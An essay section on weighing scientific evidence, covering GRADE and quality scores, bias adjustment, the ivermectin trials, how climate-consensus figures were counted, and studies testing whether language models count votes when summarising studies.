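### Disagreement between raters and the advantage given to trials

GRADE depends on judgement at almost every step, and reviewers can reach different ratings from the same studies. Guyatt and colleagues report that studies of RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for assessing bias in trials, found low agreement between raters. Review teams also set different thresholds for classing a trial as high risk. One team required a single serious flaw, another two out of seven, and a third three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two serious flaws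 reasonable, but doubt anyone will ever know how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

People agree much better about what a paper reports than about whether its flaws matter, which is harder to judge. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) cites a benchmark in which experts marked where trial documents reported items such as the sample size. An individual expert's agreement with the final consensus was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

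AI systems face the same difficulty with these ratings (discussed in a later section). *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's judgements on individual GRADE grounds agreed with the reference judgements 80% of the time. If errors on the five grounds were independent, all five judgements would match the reference only about a third of the time.

Defenders of GRADE can reply that its disagreements are visible. A reader who sees "moderate, lowered for risk of bias" can dispute that step, whereas a reader who sees "41% yes" cannot tell what judgements went into the figure. This advantage depends on reviewers giving their reasons, and it is lost if an assistant reports only the final rating.

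Critics also object to starting trials two levels above everything else. The studies of court-ordered school funding reforms would start at "low", like the weaker studies before them, because neither group used randomisation. ROBINS-I, a newer tool for observational studies, instead assesses confounding in each study. Guyatt and colleagues think the two approaches should lead to the same final rating, but they report that teams often misunderstand ROBINS-I and find it slow to use.

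GRADE allows exceptions. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. The study had no comparison group, but Guyatt and colleagues treat its figures as equal to those from a rigorous trial because these events are so rare in people who have not had the procedure. A research assistant that ranked evidence by design alone would put this study near the bottom.

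### The dispute over quality scores

A simpler approach is to award points for good practice, add them up and give studies with higher scores more weight. By the mid-1990s there were at least 25 scales for doing this. According to the University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias*, the scales had between 3 and 34 items each and often did not define quality.

In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of the blood thinner heparin for preventing clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the newer form looked clearly better only in the low-quality trials, and with seven, only in the high-quality ones. With the other twelve, results differed little between low- and high-quality trials. A reviewer could therefore have changed the conclusion by choosing a different scale.

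The total scores were not significantly associated with the trials' results, but one of their components was. Trials in which the people assessing clots knew which drug each patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, though the interval ran from 1% to 57%. Jüni and colleagues recommended examining such features one at a time.

A single scale doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how many points each item is worth. Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005), in *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, tried five ways of weighting the items in one tool on 28 studies of ultrasound in children. The rankings differed, especially for studies of middling quality.

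In 1994, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland called quality scoring "subjectivity masquerading as objectivity." In 2001, he and Keith O'Rourke made a more mathematical objection to using scores as weights. Giving a biased study less weight reduces its influence on the average but does not remove the bias, and any gain in precision is unlikely to make up for the bias that remains. A score also ignores the direction of the bias and may include items unrelated to bias.

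In an invented example, the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations. A sound trial finds an effect of 0.1 and a flawed trial finds 0.5, both with a standard error of 0.1.

| Treatment of the flawed trial | Pooled effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Half weight, because of a low quality score | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Estimated bias of 0.2 subtracted, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for that estimate | 0.13 | 0.09 |
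| Excluded | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score leaves the answer at more than twice the true effect, with almost the same apparent precision as before.

Doi defends quality scores in *Evidence synthesis for medical decision making*, arguing that a score does not need to measure bias because it only has to shift weight towards better studies, and that ordinary random-effects models ignore quality altogether. *Mastering meta‐analysis in Microsoft Excel with MetaXL add‐in* teaches a method of this kind. Shifting weight did improve the estimate in the table, from 0.30 to 0.23, which supports Doi's argument. But the improvement depends on the score correctly identifying the biased study, and different scales gave conflicting results on this in the heparin trials.

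#### Modelling the bias

The third row of the table uses a method from Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. For each study, reviewers write a short protocol for an ideal version without flaws. They compare the real study with the ideal one to find internal biases, such as poor blinding, and compare the ideal study with the question to find external ones, such as a different dose. Experts then estimate how large each bias might be and how unsure they are. The analyst subtracts the expected bias from the study's result and adds the uncertainty to its variance:

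adjusted effect = reported effect − expected bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

In the invented example, the flawed trial's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Its variance rises from 0.01 to 0.05, which cuts its weight from 100 to 20.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested this on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and an official British review had based its main conclusions on just two studies. Adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate about 10% further from zero, which made the treatment look slightly better. It also almost tripled the variance, which made the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide.

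The weakness of this method is that the experts' estimates can be wrong. If the flawed trial in the table had been unbiased, subtracting 0.2 would have made the answer less accurate. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, therefore give experts data on the bias in similar trials. They cite a study of 228 meta-analyses in which problems with randomisation or blinding exaggerated effects by about 10% on average.

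Even that modest link is disputed. The University of Helsinki's *Quality of studies included* cites a 2002 analysis of 276 trials in which neither double blinding nor allocation concealment was associated with effect size. A missing safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a particular trial is, which favours GRADE's practice of checking whether weak and strong trials disagree.

Zhang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2023) estimate the bias from the studies themselves. They model how the reported effect changes with the quality of the design, then extrapolate to the result of an ideal study. This resembles the way PET predicts the result of an infinitely large study, and it is similarly risky when there are few good studies to guide the extrapolation.

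#### Excluding the weak studies

Exclusion gave the best answer in the table, but it may leave almost nothing to analyse. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* (Jung and Aloe, 2025) examined 76 studies of classes with two teachers. Earlier reviewers had rated 41 at high risk of bias, 33 as unclear and only two at low risk. A reviewer who kept only the low-risk ones would discard 97% of the studies.

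Jung and Aloe modelled the bias instead. This widened the intervals, as it should, but the results depended heavily on how common they assumed bias to be before looking at the data. A standard model that ignored bias also predicted the data better than theirs.

### Ivermectin and the suspect trials

The case for excluding a study is strongest when it may not be genuine, because no expert can say how biased made-up data are. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, argues for excluding studies with "huge unknown biases" before any analysis begins. It describes a pooled analysis of 29 ivermectin studies, many of them very poor, that gave a risk ratio of 0.33 with a narrow interval, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

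In early 2021, Andrew Hill and colleagues pooled trials of ivermectin as a treatment for Covid-19. In their analysis, ivermectin improved survival by 56%, a highly significant result, according to an account by the editor who accepted the paper (NEJM, 2022). After serious doubts arose about some of the trials, Hill offered to retract the paper and wrote a new analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), in which he separated the trials by quality and checked the raw data where possible.

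| Evidence on ivermectin as a treatment | Risk ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One potentially fraudulent trial | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.35 |
| Trials at low risk of bias | 0.96 | 0.56 to 1.66 |
| All trials of hospital patients in Wang and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.74 to 1.20 |

If the suspect trial were accurate, ivermectin would prevent 92% of deaths. The low-risk trials showed almost no benefit, but so few people died in them that the confidence interval runs from 44% fewer deaths to 66% more. Removing the bad evidence showed that it was still unknown whether the drug worked. Larger trials later made a substantial benefit unlikely.

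Hardly any trials of ivermectin for prevention were reliable enough to pool. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) found four trials, of which one was potentially fraudulent, two were at high risk of bias and one raised some concerns.

Medical Brief reports that scientists who examined 26 ivermectin studies found serious mistakes or signs of possible fraud in more than a third. In one Egyptian study, which was later retracted, the same medical records appeared for several patients. An ordinary risk-of-bias assessment can miss fabricated data because it relies largely on what the researchers report, and they can make up a good randomisation procedure too.

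Some of the scientists who exposed these problems wanted a stricter rule. According to Medical Xpress (2021), Jack Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues argued that meta-analyses should exclude any trial that does not share data on individual patients. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022) took the opposite side in its title. The rule would probably have kept out the worst ivermectin trials, but it would also exclude honest trials whose researchers never shared their data.

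By the 2026 analysis, grading trials by quality made little difference. Wang and colleagues rated eight of their 40 trials at high risk of bias, and leaving those out gave a risk ratio for death of 0.93. Weak trials had the most influence early in the pandemic, when there were few sound ones and doctors most needed an answer.

The early reviews also show how a conclusion can be separated from its quality rating. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* describes a review that reported a significant fall in deaths even though it rated every included study as at high risk of bias and the evidence as very low quality. A research assistant that labels each paper by its stance would probably count that review as a "yes" and leave out the warning about quality.

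### The signals that AI tools use instead

Search products rarely do a full assessment of this kind. Consensus uses signals that it can attach to millions of papers, including study design, citation counts and the journal's reputation.

Study design has the best justification of the three, because randomisation prevents confounding. But every ivermectin trial with a serious flaw would still have been labelled a "randomised controlled trial", and the label doesn't show whether a trial addressed the user's question. Flawed trials exaggerate results by 10% on average, though some are badly wrong.

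Citation counts measure attention. Researchers cite papers that are old enough to be well known, describe useful methods or review a whole field, and Tay asks whether Consensus corrects for these differences. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them. The cardiology comparison of search tools showed that citation counts are not even a reliable guide to sample size.

Consensus rates journals with SciScore, a tool that checks whether papers report practices such as randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations and data sharing. It calls journals in the top half "rigorous" and those in the top tenth "very rigorous". These practices are relevant to bias, but the label describes the journal's average, so a weak paper gets the same label as a strong one in the same journal. SciScore also measures what researchers report, which may differ from what they did. Tay adds that its criteria were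 designed for biomedical research and may not suit economics or sociology well. He argues that prestige differs from reliability, but doesn't measure how closely they are related.

Vowels and Cummins's system, Kurate, comes closer to a real appraisal. It reads each paper alongside the trial's registration and protocol, scores it on eight aspects, including statistical power and selective reporting, and grades it from A to F. It then checks separately for serious problems, such as compromised randomisation or a main claim the results do not support, any of which can rule a paper out.

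The second step makes a large difference. Of 280 papers graded A, Kurate excluded 72 from use as evidence and flagged another 137 for human review, while it accepted ten papers graded D outright. As Greenland warned, a total score can hide a decisive flaw. A search tool that sorted papers by grade alone would put some unusable ones near the top.

Vowels and Cummins tested whether Kurate extracts information correctly, not whether papers with better grades have more accurate results. Kurate matched the experts on 91% of items in trial protocols and 79% in published results, but on only 63% of confidence intervals. An assistant with that error rate could identify a well-designed trial and still misreport the precision of the trial's result.

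## The case for reporting existing reviews and expert agreement

An assistant that misreads more than a third of confidence intervals might do better to report a synthesis that people have already made and checked. On this view, it should find the best current systematic review, guideline or expert assessment and report the conclusion, who reached it and when. A review team may spend a year searching for studies, asking researchers for missing results and arguing over risk of bias. An assistant that reads fifty abstracts in a few minutes cannot repeat that work, and often doesn't need to. In experiments covered in a later section, AI agents that read the current review rarely failed.

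Some questions are too broad for one review. On the causes of climate change, for example, the assistant would turn to surveys of climate scientists' views or to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments and has its own scale for expressing uncertainty.

### Three meanings of "consensus"

People use the word "consensus" for the share of papers that support a claim, the share of experts who accept it, and the strength of the evidence behind it. These can differ widely. For example, 94% of the published articles on older antidepressants were favourable, although only about half of the trials had succeeded. Experts can also agree completely that evidence is weak. In 2022, they could all have agreed that the sound trials of ivermectin were too small to show whether it saved lives.

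*AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes a December 2025 Google search answer that cited "over 99% consensus among scientists" that humans are mainly responsible for recent warming. The best-known figure above 99% is a share of papers. Mistaking a share of papers for a share of scientists does little harm here, because surveys of climate experts give almost the same number. The same mistake about antidepressants would present a pattern in what gets published as the opinion of medical experts.

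### What the 97% figure counts

The most famous count of climate papers is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). The team searched a database for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 abstracts. Twenty-four volunteers rated them, seeing only titles and abstracts. Two volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, from an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming to an explicit statement that they cause less than half of it. The two ratings of human influence differed for 33% of abstracts. After the raters compared their reasons, 16% still differed, and a third person decided those.

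A later article, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues' *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014), gives the exact counts.

| Position in the abstract | Number of abstracts |
|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause (explicit) | 64 |
| Humans are causing warming, no amount given (explicit) | 922 |
| Humans are causing warming (implied) | 2,910 |
| No position | 7,930 |
| Cause is uncertain (estimated from a sample) | 40 |
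| Human influence is minimal or absent | 78 |

The first three rows add up to 3,896 endorsements, which is 97.1% of the 4,014 abstracts that took a position, including the uncertain ones, and 32.6% of all 11,944 abstracts. Both percentages are correct, but someone who hears that "97% of climate papers" blame humans will probably think the figure is a share of all 11,944.

Cook and colleagues also asked 8,547 authors to rate their own papers based on the full text. Only 14% replied, but their ratings covered 2,142 papers, and 97.2% of the papers that stated a position endorsed human-caused warming. Among papers whose abstracts stated no position, the authors rated 54% as endorsements. Reading only abstracts therefore seems to miss many positions, although some authors may have rated their own opinions instead of what they had written.

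In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, the economist Richard Tol (2014) objected to the count because most of the papers were about climate policy or the effects of climate change, and an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what warms the atmosphere. Econlib (2014) reproduces two of Tol's examples of supposed endorsements, a paper on solar power in Kenya and one on American television coverage of climate change. Among papers on research methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of causes, the rate was 92.8%. Tol described the overall figure as a vote of confidence by the wider field in the few specialists who study causes.

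Tol also mistakenly calculated a corrected rate of 91%. He estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong, then assumed that correcting them would shift abstracts towards rejection at the same rate in every category. Because nearly 8,000 abstracts took no position, this assumption created about 300 rejections that no rater had recorded. As Cook and colleagues replied, only 1.8% of disagreements over "no position" abstracts had ended in a rejection. Using the observed rates changes the 97.1% figure by less than 0.2 percentage points.

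Tol's objection to the denominator still holds despite this error. The 97% figure is good evidence of what researchers across the field accept, but most of the counted papers did not test whether humans cause warming. Tol has no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports the conclusion that they do.

The volunteers' ratings are also relevant to tools that label abstracts. Tol found that 63% of them differed from the authors' own ratings, but only 0.7% put a paper on the opposite side. Most of the disagreement was about whether a paper took a position and how firmly.

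### Silence on settled questions

Two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, and that share may grow as a question becomes more settled. In HeraldNet's *There's no scientific debate about climate change*, Cook compares this to astronomers not bothering to affirm that the Earth goes round the Sun. According to the article, anyone who counted silence as doubt would find no consensus on plate tectonics, because hardly any current papers in that field restate the theory.

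Papers that don't state a position can badly distort a tally. Suppose that 1,000 papers touch on a settled question, and that the researchers behind 990 of them accept the usual answer. The other ten papers all state their disagreement, since it is their main point, but only 2% of the 990 state their agreement. An assistant that counts stated positions will find about 20 papers for the usual answer and 10 against it, and report 67% "yes". If only 1% state their agreement, the tally will be about evenly split, although the researchers behind 99% of the papers accept the usual answer.

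Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, calculated agreement with and without the papers that took no position. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 added to a database since 2012 and removed 282 that were not about climate science. Of the 2,718 that remained, 845 endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, 1,869 took no position and 4 were sceptical. Agreement was 99.53% when the papers that took no position were excluded, which is comparable with the earlier 97.1%, and 99.85% when they were counted as agreeing.

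Lynas and colleagues prefer to count silence as agreement. They argue that researchers who doubted that humans are causing climate change would be unlikely to publish so many studies of its impacts without mentioning their doubts. That is plausible in climate science, where researchers who disagreed would have had a reason to say so. In other fields, this rule could make agreement with almost any claim look unanimous. For example, papers on chess openings do not deny that chess improves mathematics scores, but they are not evidence that anyone thinks it does.

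The team also searched for dissent directly. They used software to score all 88,125 papers for words typical of sceptical ones, such as "cosmic" and "rays", then read the 1,000 highest-scoring abstracts and found 28 sceptical papers. This kind of search is useful for an assistant too, because a random or top-ranked sample will often miss a small minority view.

### Surveys of scientists

A survey avoids the problem of silence by asking people directly, but someone has to decide who counts as an expert. According to Skeptical Science, a 2009 survey by Peter Doran found that 47% of economic geologists, 64% of meteorologists and 82% of all Earth scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. Among actively publishing climate scientists, 97% agreed, though that group had only 77 people.

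Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) found in *Consensus revisited* that 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. All of the experts who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years agreed. Agreement among Earth scientists in general had risen to 91.1%, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*.

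When agreement rises with expertise, it suggests that the people who know the evidence best find it most convincing. But people may also enter a field because they already believe in it. Specialists in ear acupuncture probably think more highly of it than other doctors do, so this pattern alone cannot show that a field is sound.

Surveys and counts of endorsements measure agreement, not the size of an effect. Agreement of 97% that humans are warming the planet does not mean that the claim is 97% likely to be true, or that humans caused 97% of the warming. The figure would be the same whether a given amount of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by two degrees or four.

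But counting is a reasonable way to measure agreement. The mathematical flaw that Hedges and Olkin found in counting significant results does not apply here, because the raters recorded what researchers accept rather than whether each small study detected an effect. An assistant asked whether scientists agree should cite a survey or a count and give its denominator, but it needs an effect size to answer how large an effect is.

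### When agreement is evidence of truth

Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain why experts who agree deserve trust, but it applies only if they judge independently. If one expert examines the data and 100 others adopt that expert's view, the majority is no more likely to be right than the one expert.

Real scientists fall somewhere in between. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller cites the philosopher John Beatty's point that agreement on a theory may show only that researchers trust each other's results, not that they have tested it rigorously. Tol's carbon tax expert is an example. That trust may be justified, but it adds little to the specialists' own evidence.

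Diversity within a group offers some protection against shared mistakes. According to Miller, Aviezer Tucker argues that agreement is a sign of knowledge when nobody was coerced, the group is large, and its members share no interest or ideology that would explain their agreement. Miller objects that people can still agree by accident. For example, the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and their agreement does not make them right. Miller therefore also asks that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion and that researchers use their terms in the same sense.

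Shared incentives can make expert agreement especially misleading. Miller imagines a case in which all scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and studies of people, animals and cells all support them, but tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence would look strong, but the conclusion could easily be false.

*Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (Stegenga, 2011) cites an analysis of 106 reviews of passive smoking, of which 67 found that it harmed health and 39 found that it did not. Reviewers with tobacco funding had 88 times the odds of finding no harm. An assistant that only counted the reviews would report that 63% found harm and miss the best explanation for the disagreement, the reviewers' funding.

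Others think the evidence should decide whether a consensus deserves trust. The historian Naomi Oreskes looks for successful predictions, failed attempts to refute a theory, and agreement between different kinds of evidence, and argues that climate science has all three. Miller replies that this makes the consensus irrelevant, since a theory with such support would deserve belief even if only a minority of scientists held it.

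It is fair to criticize treating expert agreement as proof. Still, most people cannot check the physics of the atmosphere themselves, though they can find out who sat on an expert panel, who paid for it and whether its critics had a say. An assistant can help by reporting these facts alongside the main evidence.

### Stegenga's criticism of meta-analysis

An assistant that relies on reviews also relies on the reviewers' choices. Stegenga argues that meta-analysis does not deserve its place at the top of medicine's rankings of evidence because these choices leave too much room for personal judgement. Different people using a good method should reach similar conclusions from the same studies, but with meta-analysis they sometimes do not.

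Analysts must decide which studies to include, how to express the effects, how to score quality and how to average the results. Stegenga gives an example with two tiny trials. In one, 1 of 2 treated patients and 1 of 4 untreated patients have a good outcome. In the other, 6 of 8 treated patients and 3 of 8 untreated patients do. Treatment doubles the chance of a good outcome in both trials, so an analyst who uses ratios will find that they agree exactly. An analyst who subtracts the percentages will get gains of 25 and 37.5 percentage points and may conclude that the trials disagree.

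Some of his cases are more serious. Two meta-analyses in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal* disagreed about whether a common class of antidepressants was associated with suicide attempts. Of four meta-analyses on formaldehyde and leukaemia, the two by analysts at private companies found no causal link, while the two by academic and government researchers found a raised risk. Meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs were five times as likely to favour the drugs when the reviewers had financial ties to a drug company.

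Stegenga prefers the approach of Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist who helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether a link is causal, including the strength of the association, whether more exposure brings more disease, and whether there is a plausible mechanism. Meta-analysis can contribute to this judgement without settling it. For example, one meta-analysis found that praying for other people slightly improved their well-being, but the lack of a plausible mechanism was a reason to doubt the finding.

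*In defense of meta-analysis*, a reply to Stegenga, argues that a method is too loose only if people who apply it properly still get very different answers. If there is a good reason to prefer one choice, the other is a mistake. The formaldehyde dispute can partly be checked this way, because one team attributed the conflict to the other's omission of case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. The reply also describes the hormone DES, which doctors widely prescribed from 1950 to 1970 to prevent miscarriage. Relying on meta-analysis would have ended its use after 1954.

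Stegenga accepts that his examples show only that meta-analyses can conflict, not that they often do. Hill's approach leaves even more to judgement, since it has no rule for weighing the nine considerations. If an assistant used it to reach its own verdict, that verdict would be harder to check than a published review. Stegenga's criticism is a good reason for the assistant to report the choices behind a review, but not to replace the review with its own synthesis.

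### Outdated, conflicting and missing reviews

Even a good review includes only the studies available when the reviewers searched. An assistant that kept relying on the ivermectin analysis from early 2021 would still report that the drug saved lives. An assistant should give the date of a review's last search and look for later trials.

The assistant can then check whether the new trials would change the review's estimate much. The three invented chess trials had a pooled effect of 0.33 standard deviations and a total weight of 81.4. A new trial with 25 children per group and no effect would have a weight of about 12.5 and lower the average to 0.28, so the assistant could report the review and mention the new trial. But a trial with 1,000 children per group and an effect of 0.02 would have a weight of about 500 and lower the average to 0.06. In that case, the assistant should start with the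 new trial and warn that the review's estimate is probably too high.

Researchers call this kind of updating cumulative meta-analysis. According to *Meta-analyses*, an article on the uses and limits of meta-analysis, it may prevent delays in adopting effective treatments and reveal harmful effects early. An assistant's quick calculation does not assess whether the new trial was sound, so it is only a reason to look more closely.

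Reviews that disagree need a different approach. The New Republic's *How Should A Scientific Meta-Analysis Be?* describes how hard it is for doctors when two meta-analyses supposedly on the same topic reach different conclusions. Counting the reviews would repeat the mistake of counting studies. On formaldehyde, it would produce a two-two tie and hide the fact that the analysts had different employers.

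When two reviews disagree, the assistant should compare their questions, search dates, included studies, methods and funding. If one is older or contains a retracted trial, the assistant can prefer the other and explain why. Stegenga cites a study in which meta-analyses from outside Cochrane were twice as likely as Cochrane's to reach positive conclusions, which is some reason to prefer a Cochrane review if both are current. If the reviews differ only on a debatable choice, such as whether to include observational studies, the assistant should report both results and say what the choice was.

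Many narrow or new questions have no review. For example, a parent may ask whether chess helps children with dyslexia when the only review covers children in general. The assistant should say that it found no review of the exact question, then report the broader one as indirect evidence. If no related review exists, it can describe the best individual studies, with their effect sizes and main weaknesses, and make clear that this is its own provisional summary.

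When no review exists, an AI research assistant should not claim that "experts believe" something unless someone has asked them. *Consensus machines* (Hausfather, 2025) argues that language models tend to give mainstream answers because their training makes common, consistent answers more likely. This works well for climate change and vaccines, on which experts have written a great deal. But a model's mainstream answer is not a vote of experts, and Hausfather notes that rare or newly emerging answers get less weight by default. A model's memory is therefore least reliable on new questions that nobody has reviewed yet.

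## Whether language models count votes when they summarise studies

When nobody has reviewed the research on a question, an assistant has to draw its own conclusion from the individual studies. If it answers in prose, without a meter showing how the studies split, readers cannot tell whether it counted the studies, weighed them or repeated something from its training. To find out, researchers have to change the evidence and see how the answer changes.

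### A test against Cochrane reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the studies behind Cochrane reviews and checked whether the models reached the reviewers' conclusions. Their test set, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Because the models received the studies, a poor search cannot explain a wrong answer.

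Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. For example, one asks whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. To answer it, the model reads the three trials in the review and picks higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The reviewers had found no difference. The annotators kept a question only if studies with usable figures carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Models got the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest.

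Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, did best, answering 62% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 60%. Extra training on medical text did not help, and models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better. All 24 models failed on 53 of the questions.

The models were more accurate when source concordance was higher, meaning that a larger share of the individual studies had results matching the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study matched and 41% of the time when none did.

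A review can reach a different conclusion from every study it includes. Pooling small studies can reveal a significant effect that none of them shows alone, and reviewers may also distrust what a study reports. One MedEvidence question is about daily testing versus isolation for school contacts of people with Covid-19. The only trial found no significant difference in symptomatic infections. The reviewers called the effect on all infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this question wrong.

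### Other explanations for the pattern

Vote counting would produce a pattern like this, since a count gives the right answer when the studies agree with the review and usually the wrong one when they don't. But the 92% is little evidence of which method a model uses, because when every study agrees with the review, a model will be right whether it counts the studies, pools them or reads one at random.

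DeepSeek V3 answered 41% of these questions correctly, even though no study supported the right answer. A strict vote count would hardly ever produce the right answer in such cases, except when the studies conflict and the model treats a tie as "uncertain effect". The model was therefore probably often doing something other than counting votes.

Models also did badly on questions with only one study, where there was nothing to count. None of the 24 reached 60% accuracy on these, and accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of studies grew. One such question was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue. In a trial of people with Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 answered "lower", repeating the paper's reasoning without checking it. The reviewers correctly compared the two groups' improvements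 with each other and found no difference.

Questions with low concordance may simply be harder. To pool several small studies, a model needs figures that abstracts often omit. Average accuracy also differed by field, at 63% on cancer and blood diseases but 28% on psychology and neurology, for reasons that may have nothing to do with counting.

The models' tendency to avoid the answer "uncertain effect" probably contributes as well. Even the better models rarely chose it and often confused it with "no difference". Few papers describe their own results as uncertain, so questions with this answer are likely to have low concordance, and a model that avoids the answer will get them wrong however it weighs the studies.

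The measurement is also partly circular. To label each study, Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone, and counted the study as concordant if the answer matched the review. For a question with one study, this is almost the same task as the test itself. If DeepSeek V3 gets it right, concordance is 100% and its test score probably is too, and if it gets it wrong, both are probably zero. Part of DeepSeek V3's gradient therefore comes from the labelling method. The labels are less circular for the other models, but those models may well have misread the same studies.

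DeepSeek V3's published answers do not look like consistent vote counting either. On the heart question, all three trials individually supported "no difference", but the model answered "uncertain effect" because some secondary analyses of one trial were significant. On a question about antibiotics before breast surgery, it cited two studies that found significantly fewer infections and three that found no significant difference. It correctly answered "lower", against the count. Only one other model got that question right. DeepSeek V3 did not pool the results in either answer.

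Polzak and colleagues also tried a more detailed prompt, which told the model to summarise each study's design and population, grade the evidence using a table, and then answer from its summaries. DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%, perhaps because the summaries left out details it needed. Accuracy still depended on the reviewers' certainty of evidence, and Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models still lacked scepticism. However, this comparison grouped questions by certainty, so it does not show whether accuracy also still varied with source concordance.

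The MedEvidence scores are now mainly of historical interest, because DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 are far behind the leading models of late 2026 and there seems to be no published rerun on newer ones. Two recent benchmarks test a broader task, in which an AI agent has to find the evidence as well as interpret it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) introduces SciConBench, which had grown to 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews by October 2026. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses conclusions published from July 2026, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. A wrong answer on either benchmark could come from a missed trial, so the scores cannot show whether the agent counted votes.

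### Ten pages or ten versions of one page

Controlled experiments that vary the number of documents but keep their information much the same can better show whether models count votes. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with 15,058 passages from the web.

One question is whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Suppose a model answers no before it has read anything. Naphade then shows it up to ten passages that support the answer yes. In one condition the passages come from different pages, and in the other another AI model has written them all by rewording a single page.

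Ten rewordings of a page contain little more information than the page itself, so a careful reader would give them less weight than ten separate pages. A strict vote counter would give both sets equal weight. All four models changed their answers more often after reading the rewordings.

| Model | Changed answer after separate pages | Changed answer after rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 77% |
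| Gemini 2.5 (a Flash version) | 64% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 74% |

These rates come from about 200 questions, so chance could explain part of the gap for any one model, but the gap is in the same direction for all four. The rewordings might have been better written than the originals, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one or two original passages changed Llama's answers more often than one or two rewordings did. The rewordings had the advantage only when there were more of them, which suggests that repetition itself was persuasive.

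An assistant usually finds papers on both sides of a question. Naphade tested this situation by starting with one passage for each side, and the models changed their answers less often. Llama was then influenced more by separate pages than by rewordings, but some smaller models were still sometimes influenced more by the rewordings.

Naphade also tested whether a model can report which evidence influenced it. Naphade asked Llama to name the passage whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each passage in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine passages. Its reports were better than chance but still a poor guide to how it weighed the evidence.

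GroupQA consists of web pages, and an automated check rated three-quarters of the passages as weak evidence. One passage that supposedly argued against the diamond industry was an entry from a reference list. The experiment shows that repeated text can sway a model, but not how that model would weigh a trial of 50 people against one of 5,000.

### The same words in more records

A search tool passes its results to the model as a list of records, each containing a paper or a passage. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the text the same and varied the number of records it was spread across.

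Suppose a web page argues that chess lessons improve mathematics scores. The researchers take four extracts of 40 words each from the page. In one version they put all 160 words in a single record, and in the other they spread them over four records, keeping the order and the opposing material the same. They calculate how likely the model is to give each of two prepared answers, "yes" and "no". If the share for "yes" rises from 40% with one record to 60% with four, the effect is 20 percentage points.

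Splitting one page into four records raised the share for its side by 10 to 33 points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging extracts from four separate sources into one record lowered the share for their side by 9 to 32 points.

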